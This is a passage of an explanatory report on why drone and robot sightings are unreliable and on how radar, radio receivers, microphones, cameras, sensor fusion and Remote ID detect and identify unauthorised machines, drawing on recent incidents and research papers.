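Training doesn't remove the problem. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon UFO Files Detail FBI Agents' Report of Silent Black Triangle* compares two official records of a sighting by federal agents in June 2026. In one, the object is in view for about three seconds. In the other, it rises for ten seconds, hovers for 20 and then flies off. The times given for the agents' first call also differ by an hour. A camera doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. ScienceAlert's *New UFO Files Suggest Something Strange Is Happening in The Skies* notes that an insect close to the lens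 can look like a fast-moving light.

Expecting to see drones probably made matters worse in New Jersey. On 3 December, the FBI and state police asked the public for information about drones, and people went outside to look. In *I never saw a mystery drone in 2024. Well, except one*, a New Jersey 101.5 presenter describes visiting a dark park with his wife and finding others watching the sky. The couple saw several aeroplanes and one drone, which belonged to a hobbyist standing nearby.

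### The European airport closures of autumn 2025

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for several hours on the night of 22 September 2025 after people saw objects in its airspace. Other Danish airports and several military sites had similar incidents over the following days. The Copenhagen police said at the time that a capable actor was probably responsible for the objects.

Nine months later the police were much less sure. On 25 June 2026 Chief Inspector Søren Thomassen said they could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). They had identified no suspects and closed the investigation. Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) reported that some witness accounts and isolated radar echoes remained unexplained.

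ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026) reported that the police had not confirmed a drone in any of the more than 7,000 reports Danes had made over several days. The national police admitted that they had lacked suitable equipment, and Thomassen conceded that his force had not made its reservations clear enough. Since the police could not have detected a drone reliably, their failure to confirm one is weak evidence that there were none.

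The Danish armed forces concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military installations several times that September. Officials have not confirmed drones at Copenhagen Airport.

Belgium's crisis centre received 558 reports of drones between September 2025 and 21 January 2026, and air traffic stopped nine times across Brussels and Liège, according to TRT Haber's *Belçika'da Eylül 2025'ten bu yana 558 şüpheli dron tespit edildi* (2026). The headline calls them detected drones, but they were reports from people who thought they had seen one. Bernard Quintin, the interior minister, said the total might be too high, although some flights might also have gone unreported.

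RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency with an obvious interest in the matter, quoted a Belgian intelligence report on the same period. The report attributed many sightings to planes or stars but said others were real drones. RIA also cited the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which found that some "drones" in Belgian news footage were police helicopters and a DHL cargo plane. None of this evidence links a confirmed drone to a particular airport closure.

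Luxembourg has since had the same difficulty. *Alerte aux drones* (Marques, 2026) reports that, after an alert in mid-September 2026, a government analysis could neither confirm nor rule out the presence of suspicious drones.

### Do people stop noticing robots?

People who meet robots every day may stop paying attention to them, a process called habituation. If so, an unattended machine would stand out least where robots are most common.

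The Seoul study partly supports this. Delivery robots had been operating in both districts for more than a year when Cheon and Shin arrived. In the central district, which has around 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, almost no one stopped or showed interest. The robots did not bother couriers, cleaners and other people who spent their working day on the street. The researchers had expected the robots to be much more noticeable.

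But in the quieter district on the edge of the city, people often stopped to watch. Office workers who ignored a robot on their way to lunch sometimes patted it on the way back and said, "Oh, it's here again!" They were used to the robot but still noticed it. Both districts had had robots for over a year, so habituation alone can't explain the difference. Crowding and walking pace probably matter more.

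The campus study supports the same conclusion. Robots were new to the whole region, yet most people walked past without noticing one, so they can't have been tired of robots. Appearance may matter too. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) discusses robotic bins that blended into a busy city square, partly because they looked like ordinary bins.

A proper test of habituation would count how many people look at or report robots on one street before the robots arrive and again a year later. Cheon and Shin chose their districts because the novelty had already worn off, so they have no earlier figures to compare against.

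Familiar things can also alarm people. People in New Jersey had seen the lights of airliners for decades before they began reporting them as drones. In Denmark, thousands of reports followed the closure of a single airport. Once people hear that something may be wrong, they can start to notice and report things they had long ignored, so the number of reports depends on the news as well as on the number of machines.

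Even an attentive passer-by may have no reason to report an unattended machine where supervised ones are common. Seeing a drone is not in itself a reason for suspicion either. The FBI told reporters in 2024 that the United States had nearly a million registered drones, and most flights below 400 feet are legal.

### Finding out who controls the machine

In late 2024, trained security staff, who were much better placed than the public to identify drones, saw them over two military sites in New Jersey, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle. A defence official said the sightings were confirmed. But the military had not found the operators or launch points, and it had little authority to search outside its bases.

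On 13 December 2024, an officer at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio reported drones about 80 feet away. FBI files describe four of them flying in a diamond formation at about the height of a streetlight. The Air Force closed all three of its investigations without identifying who was flying them, according to New Jersey 101.5. In Denmark, military chief Michael Hyldgaard said he also had no proof of who had sent the drones there, but believed people could deduce it from the wider pattern of "hybrid war".

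A bystander can walk right up to a robot on the ground but still can't tell whether anyone is supervising it. In Seoul, an employee monitoring a delivery robot from a distance stepped into a shop to hide from the customer.

A report from the public can therefore establish that something unusual is in a particular place at a particular time, which helps investigators decide where to point a radar or which serial number to look up. In New Jersey, it took flight logs to show that three objects reported as hovering drones were probably aircraft coming in to land.

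## How do sensors detect a machine and tell it from a living thing?

The New Jersey firefighters mistook distant aircraft for nearby drones because they could not judge how far away the lights were. Radar measures distance directly, and other sensors pick up traces that people would miss, such as a radio signal or the exact pitch of a rotor. Most of these sensors use **non-cooperative detection**, which means they find a machine from its physical traces without needing it to broadcast a signal. Radio receivers are the exception, because they detect only machines that transmit.

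The ranges below are rough, since they depend on the size of the object, the equipment and the surroundings.

| Sensor | Physical trace | What it reports | Range | Must the machine transmit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Distance, direction, speed towards or away from the radar | 15 m for one small test unit, kilometres for large radars | No |
| Radio receiver | The machine's own signals | Presence, often direction and model | Up to kilometres if the signal is strong | Yes |
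| Microphone | Sound of rotors and motors | Presence and pitch, plus direction if there are several microphones | About 100 m in a recent test | No |
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Direction, shape, colour | Hundreds of metres, or over 1 km with a long lens | No |
| Thermal camera | Infrared given off by surfaces | Direction, pattern of warm and cool areas | Usually shorter than a visible-light camera with the same field of view | No |

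### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure an object's distance. The waves travel at 300,000 km/s, so an echo from an object 1.5 km away returns after 10 microseconds. A directional antenna gives the object's bearing, and a change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is moving towards or away from the radar. Radar works as well in the dark as in daylight, and most weather has little effect on it.

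The strength of the echo depends on the object's **radar cross-section**, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects radar back to the receiver. This differs from the object's visible area because it also depends on shape, material and viewing angle. *A Comprehensive Survey of 3GPP Release 19 ISAC Channel Modeling* (2025) gives a value for a person equivalent to about 0.73 m². A vehicle is harder to describe with one number. *BUPTCMCC-6G-CMG+* (2024) describes measurements of people, drones and vehicles on a turntable. The values for people and drones fitted a simple statistical curve, but the vehicle values did not, because a vehicle's four sides differ so much in area.

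Small drones return weak radar echoes, and *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes that their radar cross-sections resemble those of birds. Near the ground, echoes from buildings, trees and traffic, called clutter, can hide the echo from a robot or a low-flying drone.

Cheap radars also have short ranges. *CubeDN* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested two single-chip radars, of a type that costs under $350, on drones flying in car parks. The maximum range was 15 m. When one drone flew at a time, the system detected a drone 250 mm across in about 83% of its appearances and one 685 mm across in 89%. Its average error in locating the smaller drone grew from 18 cm within 3 m of the radar to 107 cm at 12 to 15 m, mainly because the same error in angle shifts the estimated position further at longer distances.

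### Radio receivers

A radio receiver picks up signals that a machine sends, such as video for its pilot or reports of its position, without transmitting anything itself. The pattern of the signal can indicate the machine's model, a directional antenna can give its bearing, and several receivers together can locate it. Some receivers can also read Remote ID.

The range at which a radio receiver can detect a machine depends mainly on how strongly the machine transmits, how sensitive the receiver is and how many other signals share the band. A counter-drone technology roadmap from MIT sets a target of up to 12 km for a radio-based system planned for 2028, but this target doesn't show that such a range is achievable in a city.

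A drone flying a stored route without a pilot may transmit very little. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), an open-source project on detecting drones by sound, describes radio interception as effective against remotely piloted drones but ineffective against autonomous ones that transmit little. Radio interception can therefore miss unattended machines, though some may still transmit. A delivery robot might keep sending video to an empty control room, and a receiver would pick up the signal as easily as if someone were watching.

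Radar, microphones and cameras can detect a machine that isn't transmitting, because any machine moving in the open reflects radio waves and light, and few move silently. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (Thomä, Andrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using mobile phone networks as radar, recommends combining radar with detection of a drone's radio link. An active link is the easiest thing to detect and reveals a good deal about what the drone is doing, but radar can find the drone even when it has no active link.

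### Microphones

A rotor produces a pulse of sound each time a blade passes a given point. The rate of these pulses, called the blade-passing frequency, is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute (rpm) and divided by 60. Two blades at 6,000 rpm give 2 × 6,000 ÷ 60 = 200 Hz, close to the G below middle C. The rotor also produces weaker tones at multiples of this frequency, such as 400 and 600 Hz, and a microphone system searches for the full set of tones.

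*Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (Ungvári, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical rotor speeds of six drones. The table converts four of them into blade-passing frequencies.

| Drone | Mass | Blades per rotor | Typical rpm | Blade-passing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mavic Mini | 249 g | 2 | 6,000–8,500 | 200–283 Hz |
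| DJI Avata 2 | 377 g | 3 | 9,000–12,000 | 450–600 Hz |
| DJI Mavic 3 Pro | 958 g | 2 | 4,800–7,200 | 160–240 Hz |
| DJI Matrice 30T | 3.7 kg | 2 | 2,500–4,200 | 83–140 Hz |

The heaviest drone has the lowest pitch because its large propellers turn slowly. The pitch ranges of the Mini and the Mavic 3 Pro overlap, so pitch alone can't always identify the model.

Sound levels fall by 6 decibels each time the distance from the source doubles, so a drone is 20 decibels quieter at 100 m than at 10 m. Air also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so Shulman expects long-range detection to rely on a drone's lowest tones. But engines and generators also produce low, regular tones, and wind across a microphone can drown out everything else.

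Marcoux and Grondin (2026), in *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection*, placed an array of 16 microphones on the ground and flew a drone up to 180 m away. Up to 100 m, their program could detect every drone sound when set to allow false alarms on 10% of the background noise. Beyond that distance it missed some. It worked well in urban noise at these ranges because the motors also made a whine at around 5,000 Hz, well above most city rumble. High frequencies can therefore be the most useful at short range, even though low ones travel further.

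Several microphones can also show which direction a sound comes from, because it reaches the nearest one first. In a simulation by Shulman, a ring of eight microphones 20 cm across gave bearings with typical errors of about 0.3 degrees in quiet conditions and between 1.6 and 4 degrees in loud noise, depending on the method. For a drone 100 m away, an error of 2 degrees shifts the estimated position by about 3.5 m. The simulation left out the echoes and gusts of wind found at real sites.

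### Cameras

A visible-light camera records an object's direction, shape and colour. It can't measure distance from one image unless the object's size is known. The camera needs light and a clear view, and a bright sky can wash out a small drone.

Thermal cameras detect the infrared that surfaces give off, so they work in complete darkness. They need a temperature difference between an object and its background, which can disappear when a robot stands in front of a wall that has been in the sun all day. They also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras, and heavy rain or fog weakens the image.

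An event camera records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness at that point rises or falls by a set amount, along with the time to within about a microsecond. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this almost eliminates motion blur and produces no data for a still background. Event cameras are also fast enough to measure propeller speed. A camera needs more than 400 readings a second to follow a 200 Hz rhythm, so ordinary video at 30 frames a second is far too slow. The paper reports that the best event-camera systems can measure propeller speed to within 0.03%, about as well as a laser instrument.

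### How much size matters

Radar range depends on size less than one might expect. The outgoing wave spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance *R*. The object reflects a share of it in proportion to its radar cross-section *σ*, and the echo then spreads out in the same way on its return. The strength of the echo is therefore proportional to *σ*/*R*⁴. Setting this equal to the weakest echo that the radar can detect gives

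*R*max ∝ *σ*^(1/4).

A radar can detect an object with a cross-section of 1 m² about 3.2 times as far away as one with a cross-section of 0.01 m², because detection range increases with the fourth root of the cross-section, and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2. Doubling the range requires 16 times the cross-section.

To a camera, an object twice as wide covers the same number of pixels at twice the distance. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 30-degree view. At 100 m, each pixel covers about 2.7 cm, so a drone 35 cm wide fills about 13 pixels. The Johnson criteria, a long-standing rule of thumb in night-vision engineering, hold that an observer needs roughly two pixels across an object to detect it and eight to recognise what kind of thing it is.

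The table applies both calculations to a radar that can detect a cross-section of 1 m² at 5 km and to the camera just described. The widths, and the cross-sections of the drone and the car, are illustrative.

| Object | Radar cross-section | Radar detection | Width | Camera detection (2 pixels) | Camera recognition (8 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 0.01 m² | 1.6 km | 0.35 m | 640 m | 160 m |
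| Person | 0.73 m² | 4.6 km | 0.5 m | 920 m | 230 m |
| Car | 10 m² | 8.9 km | 1.8 m | 3.3 km | 830 m |

A longer lens would extend the camera's range but narrow its view. With a 3-degree lens, the camera could recognise the drone at 1.6 km but would cover only a tenth of the width, so something else would have to point it at the drone.

These figures support the idea that larger machines are easier to detect, but they apply only when the sensor has a clear line of sight. A row of houses can hide a lorry from a radar or camera as well as it hides a drone. For a machine on the ground, surroundings may therefore affect detection more than size does.

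### Rotors, wings and legs

After detecting an object, a sensor system still has to determine whether it is a machine. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) describes drones and birds as having similar radar cross-sections and almost identical speeds and paths. They are easier to tell apart by their moving parts.

An object moving towards a radar at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength. The factor is two because the movement shortens both the outward and the return journey. If the tip of a rotor blade moves towards the radar at 90 m/s and the wavelength is 3 cm, the shift is 2 × 90 ÷ 0.03 = 6,000 Hz. A propeller about 29 cm across has this tip speed at 6,000 rpm. When the tip moves away from the radar at the same speed, the shift is −6,000 Hz. The body of a drone approaching at 10 m/s adds a steady shift of only 667 Hz. The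 pattern that moving parts add to the echo is called **micro-Doppler**.

A bird's wings also produce micro-Doppler, but they move more slowly than rotor blades. A wingtip moving at 10 m/s relative to the body would add or subtract about 667 Hz, a ninth of the shift from the rotor in the earlier example. Wingbeats are also less frequent, at several a second for a pigeon compared with 200 blade passes a second for that rotor.

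*Bistatic Micro-Doppler Analysis of a Vertical Takeoff and Landing (VTOL) Drone* (2025) reports that the pattern can also reveal the speed, type and number of a drone's propellers, and that it changes as the drone goes from hovering to forward flight.

Some animals are harder to rule out. A honeybee beats its wings about 230 times a second, which is within the range of ordinary drone rotors. Its radar echo is tiny, but an insect close to a microphone can still interfere with detection. Marcoux and Grondin included mosquito noise in their training data, perhaps for this reason. A missing rotor signal also does not prove that an object is a bird. Small plastic blades reflect much less than the drone's body, so a radar may be able to track a drone that is too far away to classify.

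### Using propellers to find drones

*EventRadar* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an event camera could recognise drones by their propellers when the drones were only a few pixels wide. The camera and a long lens sat on a motorised base that scanned the sky. The program first looks for small clusters of changing pixels that move against the background. It then checks whether the changes in each cluster have the regular rhythm of a propeller. The researchers recorded two drone models at distances of 700 to 1,500 m.

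The system detected hovering drones with an F1 score of 0.949 and missed fewer than 1% of them. F1 combines the share of drones found with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. When the drones moved at 3 to 5 m/s, the score fell to 0.566 and the system missed about 40% of them. It did worse still when they spun. The reported range therefore applies mainly to hovering drones.

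In one test, ranking the same set of candidate objects by propeller rhythm put the drone first 93% of the time, compared with 9% when ranking by the number of pixel changes. In a separate comparison, a kite also produced many pixel changes, but its strongest frequency was 20 Hz, compared with 136 Hz for the drone. A two-bladed rotor produces 136 Hz at 4,080 rpm, which is within the range that Ungvári and colleagues list for the Matrice 30T, one of the models in the test. One kite is too few to show how often the system would confuse kites with drones.

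The main test is also a poor measure of false alarms, because every scored stretch of recording contained a drone. The program still drew about one unmatched box for every ten stretches. If each stretch lasted a tenth of a second, as in the researchers' speed tests, that would be roughly one unmatched box per second of continuous use. Some of these were probably badly placed boxes around the real drone.

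Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2026), in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, combined a small radar with a directional microphone outdoors. They recorded four models of DJI drone flying towards the equipment, across it and at random, as well as background with no drone. The team then used a neural network to detect whether a drone was present and, if so, identify its model. They also added artificial noise to test how well the results held up.

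| Sensors and noise | Correct on whether a drone is present | Correct on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and microphone | 100% | 100% |
| Microphone alone | 99.88% | 84.33% |
| Radar alone | 76.55% | 16.28% |
| Radar and microphone, weakest added noise | 99.87% | 59.66% |
| Radar and microphone, strongest added noise | 93.56% | 39.13% |
| Microphone alone, strongest added noise | 77.76% | 25.27% |

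The radar raised detection in noise from about 78% to 94%. But accuracy in naming the model fell from 100% to 60% when the added noise had only about 1/250 of the signal's power.

The weak results from radar alone are partly due to the equipment. With its reported settings, the radar could directly measure speeds only up to about 10 m/s in either direction, so blade tips moving at 90 m/s would have appeared at false speeds. That may be why it did worse than random guessing at identifying the model. The settings also limit its range to about 50 m. The paper gives no flight distances and says the method still needs testing at long range. These results are a poor guide to how a large airport radar would perform.

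Sound can even indicate that a drone has just released a parcel. The drone needs less lift without the load, so its rotors slow down and the pitch of its hum drops. Lift from a given propeller grows roughly with the square of its speed, so if a parcel adds 50% to the drone's weight, the rotors must turn about 22% faster to carry it. A drone that hums at 200 Hz when empty would hum at about 245 Hz when loaded.

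Marcoux and Grondin used this to detect parcel drops, mainly for prisons. Their program estimates the pitch of the two fastest rotors, then compares the distribution of pitch before and after each moment, using windows of 3 to 15 seconds. It found 96% of the drops in 29 test recordings, with a false positive rate of 8%.

The result is promising, but it is weaker than the percentage makes it look. The 29 recordings covered only 23 drops, all by the same drone with parcels of 500 to 600 g. Ground microphones recorded only six of the drops. The other 23 recordings came from a microphone on the drone, which a prison would not have. Even if the program found all six drops from the ground, its true detection rate there could plausibly be as low as 54%. If the 8% refers to moments in a recording, as the paper's wording suggests, the program would falsely signal a drop for almost five seconds of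 every minute without one. Gusts and sharp manoeuvres also change rotor speed, so they could cause more false alarms.

### Why a test score can be too high

Researchers usually divide their recordings into a training set, from which a program learns, and a test set, which is supposed to show how it handles new material. The test is too easy if both sets contain pieces of the same recording.

Suppose a team records a drone in a car park for ten seconds, cuts the recording into ten clips, and uses eight for training and two for testing. All ten contain the same microphone hiss, the same distant ventilation fan and the same drone at nearly the same speed. The program can recognise the test clips from the fan, even if it has learned little about drones in general. Engineers call this problem data leakage, and the program would do worse at a site without the fan.

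Shulman measured the effect in a widely used public collection, whose 1,332 drone files came from only 257 recording sessions. Even when each file was in only one set, files from the same session could be in both. Shulman therefore retested two programs, keeping all drone files from the same session in one set and grouping the other sounds by speaker or original recording.

The comparison used a **false alarm rate** of 5%, meaning that each program wrongly flagged 5% of the clips without a drone. One program, a random forest, detected 93.7% of the drone clips before the correction and 87.5% after it, so the share it missed roughly doubled. A neural network fell only from 97.9% to 96.8%, a drop smaller than the uncertainty in the result. Clips from the same file were already kept together before the correction, so dividing individual clips at random would probably have inflated the earlier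 figures further.

Even the corrected scores come from a fairly easy test, because the sounds without drones were mostly speech and everyday noises. When Shulman simulated drones and road vehicles with overlapping tones, the random forest was right about 86% of the time. Each clip lasted one second, so outside a laboratory a false alarm rate of 5% would mean three false alarms a minute. At a rate of 1%, or 36 an hour, the neural network detected 93.8% of the drones and the random forest 72.3%. A practical system could reduce alarms by waiting for several positive clips in a row, but its warnings would come later.

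Leakage could also affect the perfect scores in the radar and microphone experiment. Ganganath and colleagues held back 15% of their samples for testing but do not say whether they kept samples from the same recording together. They had 2,048 samples of each drone and stored 256 radar frames in each file. If one frame counts as one sample, each drone's data came from eight recordings of about ten seconds each, and neighbouring frames would have been almost identical. The scores may not be inflated, but a test at a new site on a different day would be much more convincing.

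Marcoux and Grondin avoided this problem by leaving the flights with parcel drops out of training. But they trained and tested on the same drone, so their results don't show how well the program would recognise another model. Fang and colleagues tested their radar at a site that was not in the training data, and it found 85% of the drones there, about the same as before. In an office, where walls and furniture reflected the signal, it found 70%.

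### Telling robots from people and animals on the ground

Ground robots have no large rotors, so they lack the clearest radar sign of a drone. On a radar with a 3 cm wavelength, a wheeled robot approaching at 1 m/s produces a steady Doppler shift of 67 Hz, and its turning wheels spread the signal between zero and 133 Hz. The torso of a person walking toward the radar at 1.4 m/s produces a shift of about 93 Hz, but the legs add a repeating pattern because each foot stops on the ground and then swings forward faster than the body. A dog's four legs produce a similar pattern, usually with a quicker rhythm.

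Radar can pick up small differences in how a person walks. *Detection of Gait Asymmetry Using Indoor Doppler Radar* (2019) shows that a limp makes every other step look different on radar because one leg swings more slowly. Researchers have used radar to tell people from animals since at least 2009, according to studies cited in *Range-Max Enhanced Ultra-Wideband Micro-Doppler Signatures of Behind Wall Indoor Human Activities* (2020). *Pedestrian Motion Direction Estimation Using Simulated Automotive MIMO Radar* (2018) cites similar work on people and vehicles. Ground surveillance radars can use these differences to sort moving objects, unless clutter hides them.

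Robots have received less attention. Abdulatif, Wei and colleagues used a 25 GHz radar to tell people from robots for industrial safety in *Micro-Doppler Based Human-Robot Classification Using Ensemble and Deep Learning Approaches* (2017). Their best program was right 99% of the time from a single radar reading, but this may not hold on a street, which contains a much wider range of objects than a factory with a limited set of known machines. Newer papers measure how robots and other objects reflect radio signals. *3GPP-Compliant Radar Cross Section Characterization of Indoor Factory Targets* (2025) covers robotic arms, automated factory vehicles and drones, and *Path-Specific Geometric-Stochastic Channel Model for Scattering from ISAC Targets* (2026) compares robots, humans and cars at 28 GHz. These measurements help engineers predict echoes, but they don't test whether a security system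 would recognise a robot outdoors.

Few detection tests on legged and humanoid robots seem to have been published. A humanoid is particularly hard to tell from a person because it is as tall as one and swings its arms and legs. Its steps may be stiffer and more regular than a person's, and a radar that can detect a limp might also detect this difference. But that is a guess, and better walking software could make the difference smaller.

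Thermal cameras can also help tell a machine from a living thing by its heat pattern. A robot that uses 200 W turns almost all of it into heat, about twice as much as a person gives off at rest, so it may be quite warm. But its motors and computers are likely to show as hot spots among cooler panels, while a person's face and hands are fairly evenly warm. An engine-driven vehicle has a hot exhaust and bonnet. Clothing, fur and insulation blur these patterns, and at long range the whole object may cover only a few pixels.

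Video software usually sorts objects into categories learned from labelled pictures. It draws a box around each object and gives every category a score. This works well for common things such as people, dogs and cars, but the software can't identify an object as something outside its categories. COCO, a public collection of photographs used to train many programs, has 80 categories, which include people, horses, birds and kites but neither robots nor drones. A program trained only on COCO might label a humanoid robot as a person or fail to detect it. Developers can add a robot category, but they need enough pictures of the robots their cameras are likely to record.

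A robot that stops becomes more conspicuous to people but harder for many sensors to detect, because they rely on movement. Radars often filter out echoes with no frequency shift to remove buildings and trees, and Ganganath and colleagues used such a filter. According to Magrini and colleagues, an event camera can completely lose an object that stays still. Some security software also treats anything that hasn't moved for a while as background. An ordinary camera still records the robot, but a person or a program that recognises robots has to examine the picture.

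### Combining sensors

**Sensor fusion** means combining the output of several sensors to reach one decision. In one common arrangement, a radar covers a wide area and finds a small moving object, then a camera with a long lens turns towards it, and a person or program decides what it is. The radar makes up for the lens's narrow view, but the camera can examine only one direction at a time, so it may be pointed at a flock of birds when a drone arrives.

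Other systems combine sensors that watch the same place at the same time. Suppose a radar and a microphone each detect 90% of drones and have a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The combined detection and false alarm rates depend on whether the system raises the alarm when either sensor detects a drone or only when both do.

| Rule | Drones detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
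| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.25% |

Neither rule is always better. A prison might accept extra false alarms to miss fewer drones, while an airport that stops flights after every alarm has a strong reason to wait until its sensors agree. A more flexible system gives each sensor a score and adjusts that sensor's weight to the conditions, for instance by relying less on microphones in a high wind. The neural network in the radar and microphone experiment learned from examples how to combine the two signals.

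Fusion works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. A microphone can hear a drone behind a tree that blocks a camera, and a thermal camera can work at night when an ordinary one can't. Magrini and colleagues recommend pairing an event camera with an ordinary camera because the ordinary one can still see an object after it stops moving. But the figures in the table above are too optimistic if the sensors' errors are related. A building can block both a radar and a camera. A program trained without humanoids may mistake one for a person in both visible and thermal images, and agreement between the two cameras would then increase confidence in the wrong answer.

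## How is an unauthorised machine recognised, and how often is monitoring wrong?

Sensors can identify an object as a drone, but they cannot show whether it has permission to be there. A television crew's drone and a trespasser's may be the same model, with the same hum and radar echo. To tell them apart, a monitoring system compares the objects its sensors have found with the machines reporting their identity in the same area. An object with no matching identity needs investigating.

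Airliners and many smaller aircraft broadcast their identity and position by transponder, usually through a system called ADS-B. Many drones broadcast Remote ID. Companies with fleets of drones, robotaxis or delivery robots also receive telemetry from each machine, though outsiders rarely see it. Registration links a machine's identity to its owner.

Thomä and colleagues argue that drone traffic-management systems pay too little attention to drones that break the rules, deliberately or by accident. They argue that the airspace also needs non-cooperative detection, which doesn't rely on drones to identify themselves, and call this principle "trust but verify".

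| Do sensors find an object? | Does an identity arrive? | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A machine that is announcing itself | Check that it has permission |
| Yes | No | A bird, a light aircraft, an exempt drone, a message that no receiver picked up, or an unauthorised machine | Investigate |
| No | Yes | A machine outside the sensors' view, or a false message | Look again with another sensor |
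| No | No | An empty sky, or a machine that everyone has missed | None |

### Following one drone

Suppose a small object is 3 km from an airport and flying towards it at 15 m/s. Traditional airport radar cannot detect small drones, according to the review *Airport Ground-Based Aerial Object Surveillance Technologies for Enhanced Safety* (2025), so this airport has added a radar that can. Software combines several radar echoes into a track that gives the object's position, course and speed.

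The software looks for a transponder signal at that position and finds none. This doesn't rule out a crewed aircraft, because some light aircraft don't broadcast their position. Under a proposed American rule, these aircraft might sometimes have to give way to drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Over half the comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

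Next, the software looks for a Remote ID message. American rules allow a drone's reported position to be off by up to 100 feet (about 30 m) and up to a second old, and this drone travels 15 m in a second. If the radar has an error of 40 m at this distance, a message and a track from the same drone could easily be 50 m apart. The software might therefore accept any message within 100 m, then compare course and speed over several seconds to avoid matching the track to another drone nearby.

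No Remote ID message matches the object, so a camera turns towards it and an operator sees four rotors. The operator finds no record that anyone has permission to fly there, and police look for the pilot. A Remote ID message would have given them a location to start from.

Security teams have little time to respond to a drone. At 15 m/s, a drone 3 km away reaches the airport in 200 seconds. Holland Michel (2019), in *Counter-Drone Systems*, gives the example of a team that can identify drones only within 750 m, which leaves less than 50 seconds to decide what to do. The drone may also land before the police arrive. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA.

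A missing permission could also be a mistake in the records. At the 2019 Super Bowl, an FBI team was "seconds away" from acting against a drone that turned out to belong to an approved film crew, according to an official whom Holland Michel quotes.

Comparing flights with permissions can also exaggerate the number of offenders. General Aviation News (2020) reported that only 19 of 271 detected drone flights, or 7%, had FAA approval for their time and place. But the researchers had checked the flights against LAANC, an automated system that grants many but not all of these approvals, so the other 252 flights were not necessarily illegal. ASSURE found a similar gap five years later and noted that some pilots fly under other kinds of authorisation.

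### What Remote ID transmits

The American and European versions of Remote ID differ mainly in how they identify the drone.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The drone's serial number, or a temporary session ID | The drone's serial number and its operator's registration number |
| Flight | Position, altitude, velocity and time | Position, height, course, speed and time |
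| Person | Position of the control station, or the take-off point if the drone uses an add-on module | Position of the remote pilot, or the take-off point if that is unavailable |

Both systems broadcast over short-range radio such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a passer-by with a suitable phone can receive the message but can't use it to look up the owner's name. In the United States, only the FAA can match a serial number to its registration database, and it shares the result with authorised police and security staff. European countries keep their own registers of operators.

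Some drones can lawfully fly without Remote ID. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, explains that American registration rules exempt recreational drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less. Hobby clubs and schools can also apply for fixed areas where drones don't have to broadcast Remote ID. The lightest European class of drone is also exempt.

A drone's Remote ID message can also be false. American rules don't require these messages to be authenticated, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a method. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that false positions could endanger drones that rely on the messages to avoid each other. An investigator should therefore check the message against a radar track or camera image.

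Even a genuine Remote ID message doesn't prove that a person is supervising the drone, because it gives the position of the control station but not whether anyone is sitting at it. An add-on module gives the take-off point instead, and ASSURE notes that an owner can move the module from one drone to another. If a pilot fell asleep during an approved flight, the drone would keep sending a valid identity and would still match its permission. Remote ID can therefore help to find unauthorised drones but can't reliably find unattended ones. The company's own telemetry may be more useful, because it can show when an operator last responded.

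### How many drones comply, and whether police can use the data

By April 2025, 50% of the drones on the FAA's register for commercial and similar flying (207,665 of 415,095) were listed as having Remote ID, as were 31% of recreational registrations (139,166 of 456,169). McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, presents these as the shares of drones that were broadcasting, but ASSURE gives them as the shares of registrations that list the equipment. Some owners may have had Remote ID without recording it, and some registered drones may no longer fly, so the share of flights that broadcast could be higher or lower.

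Other estimates come from parties with a commercial interest. Rupprecht Law, a firm that advises drone operators, counted 4,612 registered aircraft from four manufacturers that appeared not to comply, or 62% of those it checked. Its sample of about 7,500 aircraft is too narrow to represent the hundreds of thousands on the register. SkySafe, which sells drone-detection services, found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID had identifiers in the wrong format, which it attributed to an older French standard. These owners were announcing their drones, so a system that treated every drone with a faulty identifier as an intruder would raise many false alarms.

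Police have had trouble using the data too. State, local and tribal forces that GAO contacted in its 2024 audit knew little about Remote ID. An officer who had a drone's number had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name. The FAA had 25 such agents for the whole country, and they also helped with aviation smuggling cases. They typically replied within 48 hours. An answer that takes two days may help with a prosecution, but it comes too late to use during a half-hour flight. All seven police and security agencies that the auditors asked said that having to go through the FAA would significantly delay their response.

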